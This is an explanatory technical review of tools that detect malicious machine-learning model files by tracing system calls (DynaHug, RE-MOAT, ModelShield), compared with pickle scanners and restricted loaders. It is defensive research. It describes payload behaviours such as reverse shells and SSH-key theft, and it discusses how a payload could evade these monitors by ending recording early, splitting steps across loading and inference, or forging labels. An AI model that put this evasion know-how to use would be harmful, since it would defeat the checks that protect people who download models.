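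DynaHug loads a model under strace and describes the load with two numbers for every Linux system call. The first is 1 if the call occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the second is how many times it occurred. DynaHug then divides each number by its standard deviation across the training models, because a load may include thousands of `read` calls and only a handful of `clone` calls, and the larger counts would otherwise dominate.

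The classifier is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single kind. This suits the problem, since there are millions of harmless models and few known malicious ones. In its standard form, training solves the following problem:

```
minimise over w, ρ and ξ:   ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to, for each i:     w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ   and   ξᵢ ≥ 0
```

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for training model i, n is the number of training models, and φ maps each list into a space with many more dimensions. In that space, w and ρ define a flat surface meant to separate the training models from the origin. If model i falls on the wrong side, ξᵢ measures by how much, and training penalizes it. The setting ν limits the share of training models that can fall on the wrong side. DynaHug's text-generation classifier uses ν = 0.01, according to the project page, *DynaHug*.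 It trains on 1,600 models, with the other 400 set aside for tuning and testing, so at most 16 can fall on the wrong side.

To judge a new model x, the classifier compares it with the training models:

```
score(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ,    where K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)
```

K measures how similar two models are. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they grow further apart, at a rate set by γ, which is 0.1 here. Training sets the weights αᵢ, which add up to 1. Most are zero, because only training models on or beyond the boundary have nonzero weights. A negative score means the model is unlike the training models, and DynaHug classifies it as malicious.

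In an invented example with three system calls, the standard deviation of the counts is 100 for `read` and 2 for `clone`. Every training model has exactly one `execve`, the call strace uses to start Python, so that count doesn't vary and DynaHug leaves it unscaled. All three calls occur in every load, so the 0-or-1 features are identical and add nothing to the distances. One typical model, with a weight of 1, represents all the training models, and ρ is 0.9.

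| | Training model | Harmless new model | New model that starts a shell and a second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of `read`, `clone`, `execve` | 1,200, 8, 1 | 1,230, 8, 1 | 1,250, 9, 3 |
| Scaled counts | 12, 4, 1 | 12.3, 4, 1 | 12.5, 4.5, 3 |
| Squared distance from training model | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 4 = 4.5 |
| K | 1 | 0.991 | 0.638 |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.091 | −0.262 |
| Verdict | Benign | Benign | Malicious |

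Nearly all of the third model's distance comes from two extra `execve` calls. DynaHug doesn't check which programs these calls started, so two calls that started harmless programs would have had the same effect. A payload that only read a private key might add one `openat` and two `read` calls. The extra reads would change the scaled `read` count by 0.02, far less than the ordinary variation between harmless models.

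The example also suggests why counts matter so much. If `execve` occurs in every load, its presence alone cannot reveal a shell. For text generation, DynaHug caught 1,686 of 2,025 malicious models with the 0-or-1 features alone, and 2,011 with the counts added. Nambiar and colleagues found that the counts of `set_robust_list`, `clone` and `futex` contributed most to its malicious verdicts. Linux programs use all three calls to start or coordinate threads and processes, so DynaHug may mainly detect unexpected threads and processes.

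### How well DynaHug did

Nambiar and colleagues used more than 25,000 models in their experiments and report F1 scores of up to 0.9963, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malicious models that the detector catches.

| Task | False alarms | Real malicious models caught | Constructed malicious models caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
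| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 25 of 25 | 1,986 of 2,000 | 0.9963 |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 4 of 4 | 1,985 of 2,000 | 0.9893 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 13 of 17 | 1,994 of 2,000 | 0.9930 |

The F1 scores rest mostly on malicious models that Nambiar and colleagues built themselves, because they had only 46 real ones. They report detecting at least 92.8% of the real malicious models for every task, but detecting 13 of 17 is a rate of 76%. They built the other malicious models by inserting payloads into harmless ones. They took 64 payloads from MalHug, a collection of malicious models found on Hugging Face. Another 20 came from public collections of attack commands and run through packages from PyPI, Python's public package index. The 2,000 constructed models for each task therefore contain at most 84 different payloads, so they are much weaker evidence than 2,000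 independent attacks would be.

DynaHug's settings were also chosen using malicious models from MalHug and harmless models with MalHug payloads added, and some of these seem to appear again in the final test. The results for PyPI payloads are cleaner because those payloads weren't used to choose the settings. DynaHug caught 986 of the 1,000 text-generation models with PyPI payloads.

About half of the models in each test were malicious, whereas on a public site almost none are. Digregorio and colleagues found 23 malicious files among 77,974. At its best rate of one false alarm per 2,025 harmless models, DynaHug would raise about 38 false alarms on a collection of that size, more than the 23 malicious files. At its rate for text classification, it would raise nearly 1,100.

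Forrest's idea of using the order of calls gave mixed results. When DynaHug also counted pairs of consecutive calls, it missed 1 malicious text-generation model instead of 14, but false alarms rose from 1 to 33. Nambiar and colleagues preferred the version without pairs because its F1 was higher, though someone who checks a few hundred models a year might reasonably choose the version with pairs.

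The evidence for training a separate classifier for each task is thin. In a smaller test on 400 models, the text-generation classifier made six errors, and one trained on models for all tasks made ten. The task label may partly stand in for file size, because larger files take more system calls to load. If so, giving the classifier the file size directly might work just as well.

Nambiar and colleagues also gave filtered traces to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, and asked it to find malicious loads. It scored 0.9393, below DynaHug but slightly above ModelTracer's 0.9299. Language models can use the arguments that DynaHug discards, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so this comparison may already be out of date.

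### RE-MOAT: an allowlist for each framework and phase

In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues described a design called MOAT and a Linux implementation, RE-MOAT. Their main argument is that a model, unlike a text editor or a web browser, is not a separate program. PyTorch carries out most of the steps in loading any PyTorch model, so one description of normal behaviour should fit nearly all of them. RE-MOAT therefore has a short allowlist for each combination of framework and phase, and it reports anything not on the list.

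System calls are too crude for such a list, so RE-MOAT first translates each one into an action, such as reading a file or creating a process. The translation depends on the call's arguments. `mmap` counts as a file access if it maps a file and as a memory allocation otherwise. `clone` creates a thread or a process, depending on its flags. An action also includes its target, so reading `model.pt` and reading `/etc/passwd` are different actions even though both begin with `openat`.

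RE-MOAT must also know when a phase begins and ends. It runs the framework itself, from a script that sends the process a signal (a short notification from the kernel) just before the framework's loading function and another just after:

```
os.kill(os.getpid(), signal.SIGUSR1)      # start recording
model = framework.load("path_to_model")
os.kill(os.getpid(), signal.SIGUSR2)      # stop recording
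```

The tracer records only the calls between the two signals. This is simple, but code hidden in a model file runs in the same process and could try to send the second signal early. Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that RE-MOAT can resist an attacker trying to evade it.

Before the first signal, the script imports the framework and other libraries, checks for a GPU, and triggers any set-up that libraries defer until first use. Digregorio and colleagues needed roughly 20 such steps. This pre-loading keeps the loopback socket that ModelTracer misclassified out of the recording, because the import that creates it finishes before recording starts. However, if an attacker has tampered with an imported package, its code can also run before recording starts, so RE-MOAT can miss it. Digregorio and colleagues assume that the framework can be trusted and do not try to detect this kind of attack.

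### Building the allowlists

To find out what normal loads do, Digregorio and colleagues generated 600 harmless models, 100 for each of six combinations of framework and format, and added about 1,000 public models from Hugging Face. They ran all of these under RE-MOAT and reviewed each new action by hand. If a malicious model could abuse the permission, they narrowed it before adding it to the list of allowed actions, for example by naming individual files instead of a whole directory.

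The five resulting lists cover loading and inference for PyTorch and Keras, and inference for TensorFlow. Each has 4 to 21 entries, and many entries appear in several lists, so there are only 27 different entries in all. An experienced analyst took between 10 minutes and 3 hours to check a new action. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that such an analyst could add a framework in one or two working days. They used several versions of the same frameworks in their tests without changing the lists, but a larger redesign of a framework could still cause false alarms until someone updates them.

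Some entries in RE-MOAT's list would be hard to guess. For example, Keras may run `uname`, a small program that reports the operating system type, while it loads a model. The list includes four possible paths for `uname` and permits no other program except one system library. ModelTracer would flag the same load because any `execve` triggers its rule.

### One load through RE-MOAT

Suppose someone downloads a PyTorch model to `/srv/models/demo`, and its pickle data contains code to steal an SSH key, the file that lets a user log in to other machines. The script imports PyTorch, finishes the rest of its set-up and sends the first signal. RE-MOAT then compares each action with its list for PyTorch loading. The list permits reading files in the Python environment and the model's folder, changing files in PyTorch's temporary locations, writing to standard output and error, changing the process's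 own state, and getting the time.

| What the process does | Action | Matching entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens `/srv/models/demo/model.pt` for reading | Read file | Model folder | Expected |
| Allocates memory for the parameters with `mmap` | Change own state | All such changes | Expected |
| Opens a Python module that the model needs | Read file | Python environment | Expected |
| Opens `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` for reading | Read file | None | Violation |
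| Creates a socket and connects to an outside address | Access network | None | Violation |

RE-MOAT logs each violation with the system call and its arguments, so an analyst can see which file was stolen and the attacker's address. This is far more informative than DynaHug's negative score. RE-MOAT only logs violations and does not block them, so this attack would still succeed on a machine with real keys and a network connection. That is tolerable for a scanner that runs in an isolated container before anyone uses the model.

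The list catches harmful actions only if they are also unexpected. If the user had set `/srv/models` as RE-MOAT's model folder, a malicious file could have read every other model stored there without triggering a violation. Sending the data elsewhere would still break the network rule, but a payload could wait until a later phase to send it, and RE-MOAT would catch that only if someone also traced inference.

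### How well RE-MOAT did

The first test was meant to show whether RE-MOAT could detect previously unseen attacks. Digregorio and colleagues collected eight published vulnerabilities, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch, and either installed framework versions that still had them or turned off the protections against them. They built 23 attack samples from these vulnerabilities. Four more samples abused TFSMLayer, a Keras component that bypasses Keras's safe mode by loading an outside TensorFlow model. The researchers had noticed this weakness, which was not public at the time, while studying the actions that RE-MOAT recorded for harmless models. When they reported it, the Keras developers confirmed that they already knew about it.

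RE-MOAT detected all 27 samples. It also detected four samples that act during inference, taken from TensorAbuse, earlier research on misusing TensorFlow's legitimate operations. Digregorio and colleagues finished the allowlists before running any attacks and did not change them afterwards.

The result is good evidence that RE-MOAT's detection doesn't depend on how an attacker gets in. It is weaker evidence that detection doesn't depend on what the attacker does next, because all 31 samples carry out variations of the same four actions: planting a Python file that replaces a common library, sending a private file to a server, revealing the victim's network address, or installing a key for remote login. All of these involve writing to an unusual place or using the network, and the allowlists permit neither. An attack that used only permitted actions would be a harder test.

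For the second test, Digregorio and colleagues downloaded 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. They set aside files that needed extra libraries, which left 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of these, and the team confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. The payloads ranged from single commands to reverse shells, which connect out to an attacker and accept commands.

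Raising no false alarms on almost 78,000 files is remarkable and supports the claim that models behave predictably. If DynaHug's best rate held for the same files, it would have raised dozens of false alarms. But the files that were set aside, about 12% of the total, rely on less common libraries, so they may well include the most unusual harmless models. In a separate comparison on the PickleBall dataset of pickle-based models, Digregorio and colleagues did install the extra libraries, and the lists needed no changes.

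Digregorio and colleagues inspected only the files that RE-MOAT flagged, so the zero false-positive count does not show how many malicious files it missed among the other 77,951. The test also covered only loading, so a model that waits for its first input before reading a file or contacting a server would have passed. RE-MOAT can catch such behaviour when it traces inference, as the TensorAbuse samples show.

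### Using these rules on a running server

The three rules would treat the same event differently. These verdicts follow from how each rule works, but nobody has tested the rules side by side on exactly these events.

| Event during a load | ModelTracer | DynaHug | RE-MOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imported package binds a socket to `::1` | Alarm | Probably no alarm, because it adds only a few calls | No alarm, if the import happened before recording |
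| Keras runs `uname` | Alarm | Depends on whether the training models did the same | No alarm |
| A payload starts a shell | Alarm | Probable alarm | Alarm |
| A payload adds a login key to `authorized_keys` | No alarm, unless it uses `exec` or `eval` | Possibly no alarm, because it adds only a few calls | Alarm |

All three methods could collect their data with eBPF. Tracepoints are enough to record ModelTracer's four system calls, but its checks for `exec` and `eval` would need uprobes on the Python interpreter. For DynaHug, an eBPF program could count each system call in a BPF map, and a user-space program could calculate the score when the model finishes loading. RE-MOAT needs full file paths, which the LSM hook `file_open` can provide. Digregorio and colleagues suggest using a faster tracer than ptrace for live monitoring, and expect the rest of the method to stay the same.

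However, the allowlists would need additions. RE-MOAT's lists for loading contain no network entries, and neither do its lists for inference in Keras and TensorFlow. A server would violate them whenever it received a request or sent an answer, so its administrator would have to permit the server's own port and clients but no other connections. Standard output and error are the only devices on the PyTorch loading list, so a server with a GPU would also need entries for the GPU.

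Timing is a harder problem. A scanner loads one model and stops, so every call between the two signals belongs to that load, but a server such as Ollama may load a second model while the first is answering requests. DynaHug's counts would then mix the two activities, and the extra calls could make a harmless load look malicious. RE-MOAT would have to apply the loading list to some threads and the inference list to others, or combine the lists and allow each phase everything the other needs. In Keras, for example, a combined list would let a model that was only answering requests read `/proc/meminfo`, which only the loading list permits. That permission is fairly harmless, but a server's loading list might also have to include the cloud key it uses to download models, and the combined list would let a model read that key at any time.

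## Linking system calls to model operations: ModelShield

A server can load one model while another is answering requests. The kernel records which process and thread made each system call, but not which model was involved, so a monitor needs to work out which activity caused each call. This attribution problem arises even within a single `torch.load()`, where a malicious instruction in the model file may add only a handful of calls to the thousands that the framework and surrounding libraries make.

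ModelTracer, DynaHug and RE-MOAT avoid the problem by evaluating all the calls they record while a model loads, regardless of what caused them. Digregorio and colleagues chose not to separate calls made by the framework's code from those made by code in the model file, because an attacker can take control through either.

ModelShield, Ali and Case's system, labels each system call with the operation it occurred in, such as a particular call to `torch.load()`. It records the calls with eBPF and gets the labels from small additions to the framework's functions. The labels don't distinguish the framework's own work within an operation from that of a malicious file, so ModelShield relies on a list of suspicious sequences to do this.

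### Two earlier recorders: ltrack and Dyana

Two open-source tools had already used eBPF to record what happens when a model loads. The simpler one is mxcrafts' *ltrack* (2024). An administrator lists directories, commands and network ports in a policy file, and ltrack logs file operations in those directories, each run of those commands and the traffic on those ports. Alerts depend on the logging system that receives the records, and users have to add any detector as a plugin. The example policy has no setting for a model or a model load, so if the log shows that `bash` started, the administrator still has to work out whether a model file, a launch script or a colleague started it.

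Dreadnode's *Dyana* (2024) describes a tool that opens a file inside a Docker container and records what happens with Tracee, Aqua Security's eBPF monitor. Dreadnode's *Loaders* lists separate procedures for pickle files, Ollama models, LoRA adapters (small files that modify an existing model) and several other kinds of input. Some of these procedures also give the model an example sentence, so the trace can cover inference as well as loading.

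The container roughly ties activity to the file, because every process in it exists to open that one file. But the trace still mixes Python's start-up and imports with anything the file does. The container has no network access by default, according to Dreadnode's *Getting Started*. This stops a payload from sending data out, but also from fetching a second program whose behaviour might have been more revealing.

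Dyana's report covers GPU memory, file access, network requests and security events. Of these, the security events come closest to identifying a threat. Aqua Security's *Security Events* lists the signatures behind them, including an unexpected shell, a new executable file written at runtime, and a process whose standard input or output is connected to a network socket. DefectDojo's *Tracee*, a guide to importing Tracee's results into another tool, explains that a signature match means Tracee has judged the behaviour to fit a known threat. Tracee's other records only show that an event the operator asked to see has occurred.

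Dyana can therefore flag a reverse shell, but its default signatures are for Linux systems in general. None of them covers a process that reads an SSH key and uploads it. The file read and the network connection would appear in separate parts of the report, and the user would have to link them.

### Labelling calls from inside the framework

ModelShield also runs each model in a controlled setting. It first identifies the file's format from its metadata, extension and opening bytes, since a `.bin` file can be any of three PyTorch formats. It then creates an input for inference, such as a random image, a sequence of tokens or a sound wave. If the metadata doesn't show what input the model expects, ModelShield uses the framework's usual input or words such as `bert` in the folder name. It supports 36 formats from 17 frameworks.

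Next, ModelShield replaces the framework's loading functions with wrappers. A wrapper takes the same arguments as the original function, runs some extra code and then calls the original. When a loading function returns a model, ModelShield inspects the model object and wraps the methods that run the model, such as `generate` or `predict`. It can therefore cover methods that could not be identified before the model was loaded.

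The wrapper's extra job is to write a label to a BPF map under the current thread's ID. The label consists of an identifier for the operation and its phase, loading or inference. The original function then runs on the same thread, so an eBPF program can look up the label whenever that thread makes a system call. In outline:

```
labels:  thread ID -> operation identifier, phase    (a BPF map)

wrapper around torch.load(file):
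    labels[current thread] = new identifier, LOADING
    run the original torch.load(file)

when a thread creates another thread or a process:
    labels[child] = labels[parent]

at each traced system call by a watched process:
    send the call, its arguments and labels[current thread]
        to the monitoring program
```

A payload often runs in a child process, so labels have to pass from parent to child. *Nahida* (2023) had already passed labels in the kernel, using the parent-child relationships between threads to follow a user's request through a service without changing the service's code. ModelShield uses the same idea to follow a model.

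Inheritance fails for thread pools because a pool's threads usually exist before a task arrives and may work for several operations in turn. ModelShield therefore also intercepts the Python function that hands a task to a pool, and sets the worker's label before the task begins. It also records the parent of each thread and process in ordinary memory, and can check this record later if a label is missing.

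The model runs in a separate process with limits on processor time, memory, open files and the number of child processes. The parent process keeps emptying the event buffer, so if the model crashes or a payload ends the process, the records up to that point are kept.

### Reading names and addresses, and filling in missing labels

The raw arguments of a system call often reveal little. A `read` call gives only a file descriptor, and a `connect` call gives a pointer to a structure holding the network address. ModelShield's eBPF programs look up the details during the call, because the memory behind a pointer may have changed by the time an ordinary program examines the record. They copy the IP address and port of each connection. For files, they store each descriptor's path in a map at `openat` and look it up at each later `read` or `write`. They send each record at the end of the call, when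 the number of bytes actually transferred is known.

ModelShield traces system calls for files, networks, processes, memory, permissions and kernel modules. Its list includes `open`, `openat` and `creat` but not `openat2`, a newer call that can also open files. If a payload opened a file with `openat2`, that file's path would be missing from the map of paths.

Some records arrive without a label. ModelShield copies a parent's label when the `clone` call ends, and by then the child may already have made calls of its own. Copying at the kernel's process-creation tracepoint, which runs before the child does, would close this gap. Instead, ModelShield resolves missing labels afterwards. For each record, it uses the first of these that is available:

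1. the label that the eBPF program put in the record;
2. the table of tasks handed to thread pools;
3. the label of the parent, found through the family tree;
4. a table of labels that the application keeps for each thread;
5. the model under analysis at the time.

The last step ensures that every record has a label. This is reasonable when the watched processes exist to run a single model, because the run must have caused the call in some way. But a label assigned in this step contains no more information than Dyana gets from its container.

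### Matching calls against 195 patterns

ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Most patterns are sequences of steps, each of which names a kind of operation and may also restrict its target, for example to credential files. Some steps are optional. Ali and Case based the patterns on malicious models that others had reported and on known attack techniques. They fall into eight classes:

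| Class | Patterns | An example, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of sensitive information | 83 | Read a credential file, connect to an outside address, send data |
| System manipulation | 34 | Delete a system log |
| Backdoors and persistence | 21 | Add a login key to `authorized_keys` |
| Remote control | 16 | Connect to an outside address, redirect input and output to the connection, start a shell |
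| Malicious code execution | 15 | Write a script to `/tmp` and run it |
| Privilege escalation | 11 | Change the process's user to root |
| Ransomware | 8 | List a user's folder, then read and overwrite its files |
| Cryptojacking | 7 | Run a mining program and exchange data with a mining pool |

The classifier goes through the calls from each phase once. For each pattern, it tracks the next expected step and advances when a suitable call appears. With n calls and k patterns, this takes O(n·k) time. A trace of 5,000 calls would need at most 975,000 comparisons, which is little work for a modern processor. Other calls can come between the steps, so a payload can't avoid a match just by making harmless calls partway through.

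This tolerance could also cause false alarms. Ali and Case give the example of a model that reads `/etc/hosts` to look up an address and separately connects to a server to download weights. In that order, the two actions look like the theft of a system file. Examining each thread on its own would avoid some of these false alarms, but it would miss attacks that spread their steps over several threads or processes.

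ModelShield therefore requires the steps of many patterns to be linked in one of three ways. A path link requires a step to read or write a file under the same path that an earlier step opened. A socket link requires a step to send data through the same socket that an earlier step connected. The third kind compares the number of bytes read from a file with the number sent over the network. The two need not be equal, because encoding data as text makes it larger. Base64 encoding adds about a third to the size, and hexadecimal doubles it.

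Byte counts are better evidence of theft for large files than for small ones. If a payload reads a 2,600-byte private key, encodes it in Base64 and sends it in a 3,600-byte web request, the request is about 1.4 times the size of the key, which is consistent with theft. If a model reads a 220-byte `/etc/hosts` and then sends a 900-byte request for some weights, the ratio is about 4. That should count against a match, but theft of the same file could also produce a 900-byte request, because headers might account for most of it. An attacker who compressed the data or sent it in many small pieces would also weaken the link between the two sizes.

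ModelShield generally does not report a model for opening a sensitive file unless something harmful follows, because frameworks sometimes open such files for ordinary reasons. But one published pattern matches when a model reads a credential file during inference, even if it sends nothing, and another matches when a model runs a program such as `cat` to read one.

The patterns are a denylist, far more detailed than ModelTracer's, but they can only match behaviour that somebody has described. To look for gaps, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the traces of 10,000 models that the classifier had labelled harmless. GPT-5.5 found one malicious model, which ran `touch`, a program that creates empty files. It also raised false alarms, including a confident one about Python's ordinary search for modules, so a person had to review each finding. Ali and Case then added a pattern for the new case, bringing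 the total to 195. *The Model Is the Malware*, their poster for the security conference DEF CON 34, gives the earlier count as 193.

### The reverse-shell model

On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that appeared to be a version of Qwen2, a language model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was only 10.2 kB and contained a command to open a reverse shell. Over three days, users downloaded it 108 times, and none of the site's scanners flagged it. ModelShield did, and Ali and Case published the trace. It covers four processes:

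| Process | Main events | Pattern matched |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Opens the model file, unpacks it into a temporary folder, reads `/etc/passwd`, reads the last 110 bytes of the pickle data, creates a child | None |
| First child | Loads the C library and creates another process | None |
| Second child | Starts `/usr/bin/bash`, then creates another process | Malicious code execution |
| Third child | Creates a socket, tries to connect to an outside address, writes two error messages | Remote control |

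A label alone is not enough to identify malicious activity. The first process read `/etc/passwd` during the labelled load, but this was a routine user lookup by the C library, probably connected with unpacking the archive. The malicious activity began only with the instruction that called `os.system`, in the last 110 bytes of the pickle data. ModelShield gave the child processes a new identifier, so linking the shell to the load depends on the record of which process created which.

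The attack seems to have failed in this run. The two error messages are 34 and 56 bytes long, the same lengths as the messages bash prints when this address refuses a connection. The attacker's machine was probably not listening.

The second match must have come from a looser pattern than the full one for a reverse shell. The full pattern requires a successful redirection of input and output, followed by the start of a shell. Here the shell started before the connection attempt, and the attempt failed, so there was no connection to redirect anything to. Ali and Case's results for the TensorAbuse attacks include a looser pattern, also in the remote-control class, that requires only a new socket and an attempt to connect to an outside address. A pattern this broad is useful when a scanner loads a local file, because few harmless models connect to outside addresses at that point.

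The trace also casts doubt on the phase labels. All three children are labeled as inference, although the payload ran while the file was loading. Ali and Case count 22 of the 41 malicious models in their first scan as acting during loading and 19, including this one, as acting during inference. The true share that act during loading may therefore be higher.

### What the public scans found

The first scan covered 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Of these, 30 ran code outside normal model operations, 14 showed signs of remote control, and some did both. The 41 include the model that ran `touch`, which the patterns had missed at first.

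People testing scanners probably uploaded most of the 41. At least 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and most had no downloads. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. One was the reverse-shell model. The other imitated a LoRA adapter and sent details of the host, its users and its environment variables to four outside addresses.

This helps explain why the other two sites had none. If malicious models were as common there as on Hugging Face, the scan should have found about 16 among their 40,000 models. But if people upload test files to Hugging Face mainly to test its scanners, the comparison should exclude those files, which leaves two pieces of real malware in 105,000 models. At that rate, 40,000 models would contain fewer than one on average, so finding none is only weak evidence that those sites are safer.

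Ali and Case continued to scan Hugging Face until 19 August 2026 and found 105 malicious models among another 224,164, again including two pieces of real malware. One imitated MiniLM, a small language model, and started shells while loading. ModelShield detected it within an hour of its upload, but it already had 126 downloads. The other imitated a Llama model, read the root user's command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell, and ModelShield detected it after three hours. Even a fast scan of a public site can therefore come too late for the first people to download a model, who would be safer scanning it themselves before use.

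In a separate test, ModelShield detected all 29 published variants of attacks designed to evade file scanners. Twenty-five carried a payload that accessed an SSH private key, and the other four were the TensorAbuse attacks. This is good evidence that ModelShield's verdict doesn't depend on how a file hides its payload, but much weaker evidence that its patterns cover the range of things a payload might do.

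ModelShield missed some malicious files in other tests. It flagged 47 of the 84 files labelled malicious in the PickleBall dataset, and 5 of the 8 that manual review confirmed as malicious in a sample of 10,000 models. Most of the PickleBall files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran.

It is also unclear how much the labels contributed to these results. Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other scanners, but their research questions do not include comparing ModelShield with and without its labels. ModelTracer flagged the harmless model in the PickleBall dataset because an imported library created a socket. ModelShield correctly did not flag it, but this could be because the import happened outside the labelled operation or because no pattern matches a socket that never connects.

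### Can a monitor trust labels from inside the framework?

Digregorio and colleagues decided against putting monitoring code inside the framework because, they argue, a malicious model can turn the framework's legitimate functions against that code. Their example is CVE-2025-9906, a flaw that lets a model file switch off Keras's safe mode while the file loads. They reason that a file able to disable this protection could also interfere with a monitor running inside the framework.

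ModelShield argues against monitoring only within the framework, and instead records activity in the kernel. If a payload removed a wrapper, the kernel would still record the payload's files, processes and connections. The labels for model operations are more vulnerable because they come from code that runs in the same process as the model.

Ali and Case assume that the attacker starts without the root or kernel access needed to tamper with the kernel, the framework or ModelShield. They also exclude tampering by an attacker who gains higher privileges later. These assumptions rule out an attacker who has prepared the machine in advance, but they do not fully answer the objection. A pickle payload needs no special privileges to replace Python functions in its own process, including the wrappers. The same process writes the labels, so code inside it might be able to write false ones.

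In a scanner that runs one model at a time, deleting a label would achieve little, because the fallback steps would supply another. A false phase could do more damage, because ModelShield matches loading and inference separately and a sequence split between them would not complete a pattern. A model could also split a sequence without tampering, by reading a key while it loads and sending it during inference. The broad pattern for outside connections might still catch the sending.

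RE-MOAT has a comparable weakness, since a payload could send the signal that ends recording. The consequences would be worse because RE-MOAT would have no record of what followed, while ModelShield would have a mislabeled record. Neither team tested a payload that interferes with the monitor, so this comparison of the two designs is based only on reasoning so far.

The two teams differ less on where malicious behaviour comes from. Digregorio and colleagues treat the framework's code and the model's code alike because attacks such as TensorAbuse use only the framework's own operations. ModelShield assigns labels by operation, regardless of who wrote the code that runs within it, so it covers those attacks too. A system that labelled only the code embedded in a model file would miss them.

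### From a scanner to a live server

Ali and Case tested ModelShield as a scanner for checking models before deployment. It ran on isolated virtual machines with no sensitive data, handled files of up to 5 GB and stopped after at most 300 seconds. A typical model took about 12 seconds. A clean result means the model did nothing that matched a pattern under those conditions. A payload that waits for a certain date, a specific prompt or a package missing from the virtual machine would pass the scan and could then act on the server.

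The scans do show that labels can follow a real payload from a framework function into a chain of child processes. This would be valuable on a server, where the monitor must separate the model's activity from much more unrelated activity. In one of ModelShield's patterns for a malicious proxy, for example, a process creates a socket, binds it to a port, listens, accepts a connection and then connects to an outside address. An Ollama server does the same when it accepts a user's request and passes it to a cloud model. If ModelShield labelled only the calls made during loading and inference, the server's ordinary network activity would not complete the pattern.

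However, the last fallback step would undo this advantage, because it assigns every unlabelled call to the model under analysis, and a server with several models has no single model under analysis. A version for live servers would need to leave some calls unattributed. Otherwise, the web server's own connections would count against whichever model was selected.

Long-lived threads can also carry outdated labels. ModelShield can relabel workers in Python's thread pools, but TensorFlow's pools belong to its compiled C++ code, where a thread could inherit a label when it is created and keep it while working for another model. Threads on a server may last for weeks, whereas those in the scanner end with the model's process, so an outdated label cannot affect the next test.

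The labels would help least against attacks on the serving software itself. The Triton attack corrupts messages between two parts of the server, and the attacker's code might not run during a call to any wrapped function. Ollama is written mainly in Go, so it has no Python loading function to wrap. In both cases, eBPF would still record a shell or an unfamiliar connection. But the monitor would need uprobes on the server's compiled functions, such as `llama_decode` in llama.cpp, to link those system calls to a model operation.

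## Call tracing compared with file scanners and restricted loaders

ModelTracer, DynaHug, RE-MOAT and ModelShield all run a model to see what it does. A file scanner or a restricted loader is faster for an administrator who only wants to know whether a file is safe to load. The scanner reads the file without running it, while the loader runs it but permits only selected functions.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a restricted loader and a dataset of harmless and malicious pickle models, which other teams have since used to test their own tools. The restricted loaders stopped every malicious file in this dataset but rejected dozens of harmless models. Two tracing tools, RE-MOAT and ModelShield, raised no false alarms but missed many malicious files. Most of the files they missed do no harm when they run, so the comparison depends heavily on what counts as malicious.

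### How scanners and restricted loaders decide

A scanner can list the functions named in a pickle file without calling them. PickleScan and ModelScan, two open-source scanners that Hugging Face uses, compare the names with a denylist that includes `os.system` and `eval`.

Kellas and colleagues determined why ModelScan missed nine of the malicious files in the dataset. Five files called functions that were not on its denylist. Three used an apparently innocent function, such as `numpy.load`, to load a second payload at runtime. The last had a "stop" instruction before its payload. Both ModelScan and Python stop reading there, so the payload could run only with the help of another malicious file. The denylist also caused ModelScan to reject 16 harmless models that call `getattr`, an ordinary function for looking up part of an object.

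As it reads pickle data, PyTorch's `weights_only` mode, the default since version 2.6, refuses any function outside an allowlist of a small set of PyTorch's own. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that this mode would refuse. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Users can add functions to the allowlist, but they have to judge for themselves which are safe. The developers of Flair, a text-processing library, switch the mode off so that their models will load.

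PickleBall generates a separate allowlist for each library. It starts from the source code of the class that the library's models belong to, finds the types of that class's attributes, and repeats this for each new type until there are none left. The result is a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of those it may call. For sentence-transformers, these lists have 1,087 and 61 entries, although the models in the dataset imported only five names and called two. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library.

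PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module during loading. If a file imports a name that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something later uses it. This allows many models to load despite containing leftover training settings that inference never uses. An attacker could still try to build an attack from permitted functions, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no one who had done so.

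### Results on the PickleBall dataset

The dataset contains 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. Digregorio and colleagues counted 253 harmless models in the published copy. They left out three malicious files that work only on Windows and relabelled one file that contained no payload, leaving 254 harmless and 80 malicious models. They also calculated a second set of results with another 21 files relabelled as harmless.

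In each cell below, the first number is how many harmless files the tool rejected, and the second is how many malicious files it missed. A dash means the team did not report a result for that tool.

| Tool | Method | Ali and Case (252 harmless, 84 malicious) | Digregorio and colleagues, original labels (254, 80) | Digregorio and colleagues, own labels (275, 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | File scanner | 16 / 9 | 16 / 7 | 35 / 5 |
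| PickleScan | File scanner | 16 / 5 | – | – |
| ModelAudit | File scanner | 91 / 2 | – | – |
| Fickling | File scanner with an optional restricted loader | 252 / 82 | 96 / 0 | 117 / 0 |
| `weights_only` | Restricted loader | – | 96 / 0 | 117 / 0 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 51 / 0 | 52 / 0 | 73 / 0 |
| ModelTracer | Call tracing | – | 1 / 38 | 1 / 17 |
| DynaHug | Call tracing | 252 / 0 | – | – |
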